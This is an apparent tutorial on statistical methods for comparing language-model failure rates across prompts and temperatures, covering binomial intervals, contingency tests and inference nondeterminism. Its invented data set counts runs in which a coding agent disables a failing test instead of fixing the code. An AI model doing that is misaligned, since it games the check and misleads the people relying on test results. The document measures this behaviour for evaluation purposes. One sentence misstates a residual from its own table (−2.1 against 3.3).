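# Statistical methods for comparing failure rates across prompts and temperatures in language-model evaluations

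## What is counted and compared

Evaluators of language models often want to know whether a model misbehaves more under some conditions than under others. A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chance usually affects which token it chooses, so the same instructions can produce acceptable behaviour in one trial and misconduct in the next. Because a single trial shows little, evaluators run the model many times under each condition, count the failures and compare the rates, using statistical methods developed for yes-or-no outcomes in fields such as medicine. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) argued that evaluations are experiments and that the literature on them had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

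Suppose a model fails in 3 of 150 runs (2%) under one prompt and in 18 of 150 (12%) under another. The prompt may be responsible, but two batches of 150 runs can also differ by chance when the model's failure rate is the same in both. How large a gap chance can produce depends on the two totals, how many different tasks the runs covered, and which settings changed along with the prompt.

### Runs, items and cells

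A *run* is one sampled completion, or one agent episode in which the model works through many steps with tools. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, scores each run as a failure or not. The calculations below treat the judge's labels as correct, although judges make mistakes. An *item* is one test task or scenario, which the evaluator may run many times. A *prompt variant* is one wording or framing of the instructions, and the evaluator applies it to every item. *Temperature* is a number that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

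A *mode* is any categorical setting other than temperature, such as the prompt condition or whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. A mode can change even when the evaluator changes no settings. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users cannot switch off that model's reasoning but can choose an effort level, which defaults to medium rather than the older Opus 5's high. An evaluator who moves from one model to the other without ever setting the effort level therefore changes both the model and the effort level.

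A *cell* is one combination of settings, such as variant B at temperature 0.7. The *failure rate* of a cell is the probability that a run in it fails. The evaluator estimates this probability by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs.

The definition doesn't specify whether the probability refers to the items in the test or to all the tasks of that kind that a user might set. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, argues for the wider reading, in which the items are a sample from an unseen "question universe" and the quantity of interest is the average over that universe. Under this reading, chance affects the result through both the choice of items and the individual runs. Miller writes the score on item i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that item over infinitely many runs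 and ε_i is the random deviation of a particular run from that average. Running the same item repeatedly averages out ε_i, but only adding more items reduces the error that comes from the choice of items.

### Temperature

At each step the model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, its logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which T is the temperature:

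p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice among the tokens. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between scores and sharpens the distribution, while a large T flattens it. If there are only two tokens and their scores are two units apart, the lower-scoring token has a probability of 11.9% at temperature 1.0, 5.4% at 0.7 and 0.13% at 0.3. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy choice, taking the highest-scoring token every time. The less likely token leads to a failure on some items but not others, so an evaluator cannot predict from the formula alone whether the failure rate will rise or fall.

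A low temperature is therefore a different condition to measure. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier numbers, but Miller advises against this unless the lower temperature is the object of study. He gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1, so its average error rate is one third. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly on questions where that chance was above one half and always incorrectly on the rest, so the average error rate for the same model and questions drops to one quarter.

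Repeated runs on hosted models often differ even under greedy decoding, which should make them identical. Anthropic's *Method* reference page for the temperature setting says that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, describes sampling Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The completions included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 shared their first 102 tokens, then diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

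The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes a sum. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size changes the order. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs. Once He substituted arithmetic that gives the same result at every batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. A fixed random seed would not have achieved this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed makes the sampling repeatable but leaves the numerical variation in place. Outputs can also diverge when a server reuses stored computation for the opening of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with every request sent alone, and cites an earlier study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark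 scores by up to 16.6 points.

The effect on failure counts is probably uneven. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several types of processor and found that this variation hardly matters for probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, similarly claims that the variation remaining at temperature 0 is limited to the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. Reasoning models are more exposed because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in their early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. Different texts can still receive the same verdict, and a judge checking Feynman's birthplace would probably accept both versions. But an evaluator who runs one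 prompt variant on Monday and the other on Friday risks mistaking a change in the server for an effect of the wording. Interleaving the variants removes most of that risk.

Some models do not let evaluators vary the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that any non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the parameter and ignores it. Without an error, an evaluator may not notice that a table with three temperature columns from such a model holds three samples of a single condition.

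### An invented data set

The following data are invented. An evaluator tests a coding agent on ten items, and a failure is a run in which the agent disables a failing test instead of repairing the code. Variant A gives neutral instructions, and variant B adds deadline pressure. The evaluator runs every item five times in every cell, which makes 50 runs per cell and 300 in all.

| Failures / runs | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All temperatures |
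|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A (neutral) | 0/50 (0%) | 1/50 (2%) | 2/50 (4%) | 3/150 (2%) |
| Variant B (deadline) | 3/50 (6%) | 6/50 (12%) | 9/50 (18%) | 18/150 (12%) |
| Both variants | 3/100 (3%) | 7/100 (7%) | 11/100 (11%) | 21/300 (7%) |

Here are the same 21 failures by item, pooled over temperature, so that each entry counts failures in 15 runs:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
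|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Variant B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

### Three ways to state the gap

The *risk difference* is one failure rate minus the other, here 12% minus 2%, or 10 percentage points. It is often the most useful figure for deciding whether to deploy the agent, because it gives the number of extra failures, here ten per hundred runs. The *risk ratio* is one rate divided by the other, here 6.

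The *odds ratio* divides the odds of failure for one variant by those for another. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), or failures per non-failure. Variant B has odds of 18/132, about 0.136, and variant A has odds of 3/147, about 0.020, so the odds ratio is 6.7. It is close to the risk ratio here because failures are rare. With failure rates of 40% and 80%, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 6, so reading "six times the odds" as "six times as often" would be badly wrong. Statisticians use odds ratios despite this risk because they work well in regression models and because the odds ratio for success is exactly the inverse of the one for failure. Risk ratios lack that symmetry. Variant B fails six times as often as variant A but succeeds 0.90 times as often.

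| B compared with A | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 | 6 points | undefined | undefined |
| T = 0.7 | 10 points | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| T = 1.0 | 14 points | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| All temperatures | 10 points | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the gap in failure rates widens in percentage points but narrows as a ratio. Whether deadline pressure does more harm at high temperature therefore depends on whether the evaluator compares differences or ratios.

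### Chance, p-values and intervals

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the two true failure rates are equal and the observed gap is due to chance. A *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as far from equality as the one observed. We can approximate it here with coin tosses. Each variant had 150 runs, so if the wording made no difference, each of the 21 failures was about equally likely to fall under A or B. The probability of a split of 3 to 18 or more uneven, in either direction, is then roughly the probability that 21 tosses of a fair coin give at most 3 heads or at most 3 tails, which is 0.0015, or about one in 670. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is well below that.

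The calculation assumes that the 21 failures are independent, though, and the table by item gives some reason to doubt that. It also assumes that the prompt is harmless, so the p-value of 0.0015 is not the probability that it is. A large p-value would not have shown that the two rates are equal, because small experiments often produce large p-values even when the rates differ.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for a rate or a difference, which is usually more useful than just a test of whether the difference is zero. The standard method, which Miller describes for evaluations, starts with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a failure rate p from n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Variant B has a standard error of 2.7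 points and an interval from 6.8% to 17.2%. For a difference between two independent rates, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here it is 2.9 points, and the interval for the risk difference is 4.3 to 15.7 points.

If an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. A nominal 95% method with 80% coverage misses the true value four times as often as it should, and an evaluator cannot detect this from a single interval.

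### Few failures, ordered temperatures, repeated items

Variant A at temperature 0.3 had no failures in 50 runs, so the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. But 50 runs without a failure don't prove that the agent never disables a test. Pooling over temperature gives variant A an interval that starts at −0.2%, which is impossible for a rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as the number of independent observations grows. This happens slowly when the outcome is rare, so 3 failures in 150 runs is a small sample for this purpose.

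Failures rise from 3 to 7 to 11 per hundred runs as the temperature increases from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.0, and the rise appears under both variants. A test that treats the temperatures as unrelated labels would return the same p-value if someone shuffled the columns. It therefore doesn't use the steadiness of the rise, which is a good part of the evidence when there are so few failures.

Finally, the runs repeat the same items. Items 1 and 2 produced 15 of the 21 failures, while items 6 to 10 produced none in 150 runs. Miller warns that a standard error computed over all the repeated answers together is invalid, because answers to the same question are not independent draws. The interval from 4.3 to 15.7 points has this defect because it was computed as if all 300 runs were independent, although they cover only ten items.

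## Intervals for a single failure rate when failures are few

### Where the standard interval goes wrong

The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) comes from scoring each run as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n. The evaluator doesn't know the true rate p, so the standard interval, which statisticians call the *Wald interval*, uses the observed rate p̂ in its place:

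p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Because of this substitution, when chance makes the observed rate too low, it also makes the standard error too small, so the interval is both too low and too narrow. With 0 failures in 50 runs, its width is zero. In the invented data, variant B at temperature 0.3 has 3 failures in 50 runs, and its Wald interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the impossible negative values but leave the upper limit several percentage points lower than better methods give.

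Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) state in *Position*, a conference paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, that the lower limit is negative whenever p̂ is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). For 50 runs the threshold is 7.1%, so three failures give a negative lower limit. Adding runs barely changes the threshold when it is expressed as a number of failures, so three failures in 5,000 runs also give a negative lower limit.

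### Wilson's interval

E. B. Wilson's method of 1927 avoids the substitution. It takes each candidate value of p in turn and asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies. The interval consists of every candidate that passes:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Take 3 failures in 50 runs. If the true rate were 16%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the observed 6% would lie 1.93 standard errors away, so 16% stays in. If the true rate were 2%, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the observed rate would lie 2.02 standard errors away, so 2% drops out. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits (z is 1.96):

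[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 50 runs, the limits are 2.1% and 16.2%, so the interval is not centred on the observed 6%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains the midpoint as the rate after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes and half failures. Here the midpoint is 4.92 failures in 53.84 runs, or 9.1%. The Agresti-Coull interval is based on the same idea and is easy to calculate by hand. Adding two failures and two non-failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula gives 1.5% to 17.0%.

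### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures in n independent runs is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of getting the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of getting that number or more is 2.5%. For 3 failures in 50 runs, the limits are 1.3% and 16.5%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it produces a wider interval.

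A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes the evaluator's beliefs about the failure rate p before seeing the data. Under the uniform prior, all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After x failures in n runs, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a posterior distribution, Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) on the range from 0 to 1. Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*. For 3 failures in 50 runs, the posterior is Beta(4, 48) and the interval is 2.2% to 16.2%. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. A confidence interval does not support this claim, although readers often interpret it that way.

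| Method | 0 failures in 50 | 3 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 12.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 16.2% |

### What zero failures rule out

Variant A had no failures in 50 runs at temperature 0.3, so its upper limits are easy to check. Wilson's formula reduces to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/53.84. The Clopper-Pearson limit solves (1 − p)^50 = 0.025, because (1 − p)^50 is the probability of 50 runs without a failure. The posterior is Beta(1, 51), whose upper limit solves (1 − p)^51 = 0.025.

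When a batch has no failures, an evaluator usually wants only an upper limit and can put the whole 5% of allowed error on that side. The equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, whose solution is close to 3/n (the *rule of three*) because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. For 50 runs, the rule gives 6%, while the exact limit is 5.8%. The two-sided limit of 7.1% is higher because it allows only 2.5% of error on the upper side.

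By this rule, an evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to put the upper limit at 1%, and about 3,000 to put it at 0.1%. Fifty clean runs are strong evidence against a failure rate of 10%, since an agent with that rate would complete all 50 without a failure only about once in 200 attempts. But an agent that disables a test in 2% of runs would have 50 clean runs 36% of the time, and an agent that disables one in 0.5% of runs would have them 78% of the time. At the 0.5% rate, 10,000 runs in deployment would produce about 50 disabled tests.

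The limit also applies only to the conditions in which the evaluator ran the agent, and it assumes independent runs. The 50 runs here are five runs of each of ten items. If repeats of an item always had the same outcome, the cell would hold only ten independent observations and the one-sided limit would be 26%.

### How often the intervals hold the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals for every data set at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then compared each level with the share of intervals that contained the true rate. The results hardly changed across five random seeds.

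The Wald interval fell short of its nominal coverage, most severely in the smallest data sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the estimate varies, also contained the true rate too rarely. It cannot help when a cell has no failures, because resampling 50 non-failures never produces a failure. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary and so contained the true rate more often than they needed to. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Anglin's separate simulations, with 10 to 250 observations, also found the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap to be the least accurate.

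The main simulation provides limited evidence about rare failures. Only about a tenth of its true rates were below 10%. It also drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which guarantees that method the right coverage on average. Testing the method with true rates that don't follow its prior is fairer.

### Is a uniform prior reasonable for rare failures?

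Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is arbitrary and can strongly affect the result. Bowyer and colleagues reply that with a uniform prior, the benchmark results determine the error bars. They concede that the right informative prior could give narrower intervals, but evaluators seldom know it. In their simulations where the true rates did not follow the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small data sets, but this problem faded quickly as the data grew. Coverage was generally at least as high as that of the Wald interval.

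Those extra simulations did not go far into the low failure rates that matter here. One set drew rates averaging about 17%, and the most extreme fixed rate was 95% success, or 5% failure. The uniform prior looks strange for misconduct that happens once in a hundred runs, because its mean is 50% and it gives a 90% probability to failure rates above 10%.

The uniform prior does less harm than this objection suggests, because it affects the posterior mean only as much as two extra runs, one of them a failure. After 0 failures in 50 runs, the mean is 1/52, or 1.9%. The choice of prior does affect the upper limit, though. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more of its probability near 0% and 100%. Its mean is also 50%, yet it lowers the upper limit for these 50 runs from 7.0% to 4.9%. An evaluator who was confident that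 failures are rare might choose Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, and would report an upper limit of 2.4%. Reaching that limit under the uniform prior would take 148 runs without a failure, so the low limit would come mostly from the prior. The objection is therefore much stronger against informative priors in safety work than against the uniform prior.

At small sample sizes it is possible to calculate coverage exactly, by adding up the binomial probabilities of all the results whose interval contains the true rate. For nominal 95% intervals from 50 runs, this gives:

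| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 0.35% | 16.1% | 83.9% | 98.7% | 83.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 91.1% | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| 2% | 63.5% | 92.2% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| 6% | 80.7% | 97.1% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 12% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.4% |

The zero in the last column arises because the credible interval excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior even when there were no failures. The interval then starts at 0.05%, and no other result gives a lower starting point. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) describes the same defect and favors Wilson's interval for general use, reserving Clopper-Pearson for cases where it is essential to be conservative. For a cell with no failures, a Bayesian can fix the problem by reporting the most probable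 95% of the posterior instead, which runs from 0% to 5.7%.

Wilson's interval also has coverage below the nominal level at some true rates. In the rows up to 6%, however, its upper limit is never too low, because even a batch with no failures has an upper limit of 7.1%. The interval misses only when a batch happens to have so many failures that the lower limit is above the true rate, which makes the agent look worse than it is. The Wald interval mostly misses in the other direction and makes the agent look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake in a safety evaluation.

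### When the standard interval is good enough

Miller recommends the Wald interval for yes-or-no scores when an evaluation has "a large number of questions", but he gives no minimum. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple designs. The Wald interval does well in his examples. The smallest uses HumanEval, a real coding test with 164 questions, and an invented model with an error rate of about 16%. With 27 errors, the Wald interval is 10.8% to 22.1% and Wilson's is 11.6% to 22.9%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and in their title they advise against it only below "a few hundred datapoints". They chose that vague wording to avoid suggesting that a fixed threshold exists.

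For rare failures, a threshold in runs would mislead anyway. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated the Wald interval's coverage for 600 observations. It was 94.5% when the true rate was 10% and 93.1% when the rate was 1%, but only 45.2% when the rate was 0.1%, because more than half of such samples contain no events at all. The expected number of failures, n times p, is a better guide:

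| True rate | About 15 expected failures | Wald coverage | About 90 expected failures | Wald coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 runs | 93.3% | 860 runs | 95.0% |
| 1% | 1,500 runs | 92.5% | 9,500 runs | 95.2% |
| 0.1% | 15,000 runs | 93.3% | 96,000 runs | 95.0% |

These figures also come from McGrath and Burke, who found that the Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals all have similar coverage once the sample reaches the size given in the first column of runs. A common textbook rule requires only five expected failures, which is too lenient. With 680 runs and a true failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is almost seven, but the Wald interval contains the true rate only 90.2% of the time.

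By this measure, Miller's advice suits a benchmark on which models fail often, but it can be wrong for a much larger benchmark that tests for rare misconduct. The Wilson interval takes hardly more work and is no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval even where it is adequate. None of the six cells in the invented data has more than nine failures. Pooled over temperature, variant B has 18 failures, and its Wald interval (6.8% to 17.2%) is close to its Wilson interval (7.7% to 18.2%). Variant A has only 3 failures in 150 runs, and its Wald interval (−0.2% to 4.2%) includes impossible negative rates, while its Wilson interval (0.7% to 5.7%) does not.

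## Chi-squared and Fisher's exact tests on tables of counts

Testing whether two failure rates differ requires a method that considers both counts together, because separate intervals around each rate do not settle the question. In the invented data at temperature 1.0, variant A failed in 2 of 50 runs and variant B in 9 of 50, with Wilson intervals of 1.1% to 13.5% and 9.8% to 30.8%. The intervals overlap, but the true rates could be equal within the overlap only if A's estimate were much too low and B's much too high. The usual methods for comparing the counts start from a *contingency table*, which lists failures and non-failures under each condition.

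### The chi-squared test

Karl Pearson introduced the chi-squared test in 1900. It compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the conditions made no difference. In the invented data, 21 of the 300 runs failed. If the wording had no effect, each variant's 150 runs should contain about half of those failures. The expected count for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For variant A's failures, this is 150 × 21 / 300, or 10.5. The table shows expected counts in brackets.

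| | Failures | Non-failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 3 (10.5) | 147 (139.5) | 150 |
| Variant B | 18 (10.5) | 132 (139.5) | 150 |
| Both | 21 | 279 | 300 |

The test statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed (O) and expected (E) counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 7.5²/10.5 + 7.5²/10.5 + 7.5²/139.5 + 7.5²/139.5 = 11.52

Each squared gap is divided by the expected count because larger counts vary more by chance. A gap of 7.5 is much more surprising when the expected count is 10.5 than when it is 139.5, so the failures contribute 10.7 of the chi-squared statistic of 11.5.

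Computing a p-value from the statistic requires the *degrees of freedom*, the number of entries free to vary once the row and column totals are known. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. A two-by-two table therefore has one, since any single entry determines the other three. In that case, if the wording makes no difference, χ² behaves roughly like the square of a standard normal variable. The square root of 11.52 is 3.39, and a standard normal variable is at least that far from zero, in either direction, with probability 0.0007.

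Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, recounts that Pearson used three degrees of freedom rather than one for a two-by-two table until R. A. Fisher pointed out the error in 1922. Udny Yule then published results from 350 such tables, which he had generated with mechanical devices, and they agreed with Fisher. At temperature 1.0, where χ² is 5.01, Pearson's mistake would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.17.

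The test assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluator pasted every run into the spreadsheet twice, the table would contain no new information, but χ² would double to 23.04 and the p-value would drop to about 0.000002. Repeated runs of the same item can inflate χ² in the same way, though less severely. Fisher's exact test, described below, also assumes independence.

### Tables with more than two conditions

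The same calculation works for three or more prompt variants, or for all six cells of the invented data at once. Each cell has 50 runs, so all six have the same expected number of failures, 3.5. The chi-squared statistic is 17.67 with five degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.003.

This result shows only that the six rates are unlikely to be all equal. To find which cells are responsible, the evaluator can calculate an *adjusted residual* for each:

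(O − E) / √(E × (1 − row total/N) × (1 − column total/N))

Here N is the total number of runs. If the conditions make no difference, each residual is roughly standard normal, so values above about 2 or below about −2 deserve attention.

| Cell | Failures | Expected | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, T = 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 | −2.1 |
| A, T = 0.7 | 1 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| A, T = 1.0 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
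| B, T = 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| B, T = 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B, T = 1.0 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Variant B at temperature 1.0 stands out most, with a residual of −2.1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of six residuals will fairly often exceed 2 in absolute value by chance. The overall test also does not separate the effect of the wording from that of the temperature.

### Fisher's exact test

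The chi-squared test gets its p-value from a smooth curve that approximates how counts behave, and the approximation is doubtful when the counts are tiny. At temperature 0.3, variant A had no failures and variant B had three, so the expected number of failures is 1.5 for each. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Frank Yates worked it out in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test* (1934), after Fisher suggested the idea to him.

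Suppose the wording makes no difference. Then the three failures are just three of the 100 runs, and chance alone determined which variant they fell under. The first failure has a probability of 50/100 of belonging to variant B. If it does, 49 of the remaining 99 runs belong to B, and then 48 of 98. The probability that all three fall under B is therefore 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98, or 0.121. More generally, the probability that k of the three fall under A is

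P(k) = C(50, k) × C(50, 3 − k) / C(100, 3)

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*, and with three failures it has only four possible outcomes:

| Failures under A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12.1% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 12.1% |

A three-to-zero split in the other direction would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.121 + 0.121 = 0.242. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.079 for the same counts.

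The formula does not contain the agent's failure rate, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it. Yates began with two binomial distributions that share an unknown rate and kept only the tables with the observed total number of failures. The rate contributes the same factor to the probability of each of these tables, so it cancels.

For the pooled table, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0010. The coin-toss approximation in the first section gave 0.0015, which was slightly too high. Each failure assigned to a variant uses up one of that variant's 150 runs, so lopsided splits are less likely than with independent coin tosses.

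When the variants have unequal numbers of runs, the distribution is lopsided and statisticians disagree about what "equally extreme" means. The usual version, the Fisher-Irwin test, adds the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. Yates preferred to double the one-sided p-value. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) compares 8 events in 14 with 1 in 7. The Fisher-Irwin p-value is 0.159 and doubling gives 0.157, but a third definition, Blaker's, gives 0.087. With equal numbers of runs, as in the invented data, Fisher-Irwin and doubling always agree.

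### Why the two tests disagree

Two adjustments give results between or near those of the two tests. Yates's *continuity correction* accounts for the chi-squared test's use of a continuous curve for counts that can only change in whole steps. It shrinks each gap between observed and expected counts by half a run before squaring it. At temperature 1.0, the gap falls from 3.5 to 3.0 and the p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.055. The *mid-p* version of Fisher's test adds half the probability of the observed outcome to the full probability of more extreme ones. The table also includes Boschloo's test, which the next part explains.

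| A against B | Chi-squared | Yates correction | Fisher | Mid-p | Boschloo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 (0/50, 3/50) | 0.079 | 0.241 | 0.242 | 0.121 | 0.19 |
| T = 0.7 (1/50, 6/50) | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| T = 1.0 (2/50, 9/50) | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.035 |

An evaluator using a 0.05 cutoff would report a difference at temperature 1.0 with three of these tests and no difference with the other two. Testing the three temperatures separately also raises the chance of a false positive, which requires a separate correction for multiple comparisons. All five tests give the same result on the pooled counts, where the evidence of a difference is much stronger.

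The disagreement arises because Fisher's p-values come in large steps. There were 11 failures at temperature 1.0. A split of 2 to 9 gives a p-value of 0.051, and the next more extreme split, 1 to 10, gives 0.008. With 11 failures, a cutoff of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a cutoff of 0.008. With fewer failures, the test may be unable to reach significance at all. If 100 runs produce five failures, all under one variant, the p-value is still 0.056. Significance requires at least six, so the evaluator could have known that the three failures at temperature 0.3 could not produce a significant result.

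The steps make Fisher's test *conservative*, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its nominal rate allows. Suppose both variants have the same true failure rate, the evaluator runs each 50 times, and any p-value below 0.05 counts as a difference. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every table that would trigger a false alarm gives these rates:

| True failure rate of both variants | Chi-squared | Mid-p | Fisher |
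|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 7% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 11% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.9% |

At a failure rate of 3%, Fisher's test gives a false positive in about one in 600 comparisons instead of one in 20. Such a low false-positive rate is a drawback in a safety evaluation because the test also misses more real differences.

### Should the total number of failures be fixed?

These false-alarm rates average over every possible total, while Fisher's test uses only tables with the observed total. Statisticians have argued about this restriction, called *conditioning on the margins*, since the 1940s.

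In 1945 G. A. Barnard objected to Fisher's test with a small example, equivalent to giving each of two variants three runs and seeing all three fail under one and none under the other. If the variants share a failure rate of one half, this table has probability (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, and any other shared rate makes it less likely. Fisher's test gives it a probability of 1/20, and Barnard concluded that the test discarded evidence.

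Yates replied in 1984 by writing Barnard's 1/64 as the product of two probabilities. The probability of exactly three failures in six runs is 20/64, and the probability that all three fall under one particular variant, given that there are three, is 1/20. The dispute is over whether the first factor belongs in the p-value. Yates thought it did not, because the total number of failures indicates how sensitive the experiment was but almost nothing about which variant is worse.

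Yates supported this with a bet on two samples of five, each from a source with a success rate of one half. The bet wins if the first sample contains at least three more successes than the second. The overall chance of winning is 5.5%, but it depends on the combined number of successes. With five in total the chance is 10.3%, with four or six it is 2.4%, and with two or fewer it is zero. Someone who kept betting at the overall odds against a gambler who knew the total would lose money. Yates inferred that a p-value should use the total once it is known.

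Barnard had accepted this view by 1949, but *What is a randomization test?* (2022) notes that researchers still use the test he abandoned because they believe it is more powerful. The same paper argues that much of the controversy comes from confusing two situations. In a trial that assigns patients to treatments at random, the random assignment itself justifies Fisher's calculation. When the data are samples from two binomial distributions, there was no random assignment, and the calculation only proceeds as if there had been. An evaluator who runs every item under both prompts is in the second situation.

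The argument for dropping the condition is about power. Fay and Hunsberger report that conditional tests are generally less powerful than the best unconditional ones, because an unconditional test has many more possible tables, so its p-values come in finer steps. Yates regarded this difference in power as an artefact of fixed cutoffs. He argued that a researcher who reports the actual p-value need not worry about how often it would fall below 0.05.

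That reply works well for a published estimate, where a reader can see that p-values of 0.051 and 0.035 are nearly the same evidence. It is less persuasive when a developer has committed in advance to delay a release if p is below 0.05. The developer then has good reason to care how often the rule makes mistakes over many evaluations. Because the number of failures will differ between evaluations, the relevant error rate is the unconditional one.

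### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

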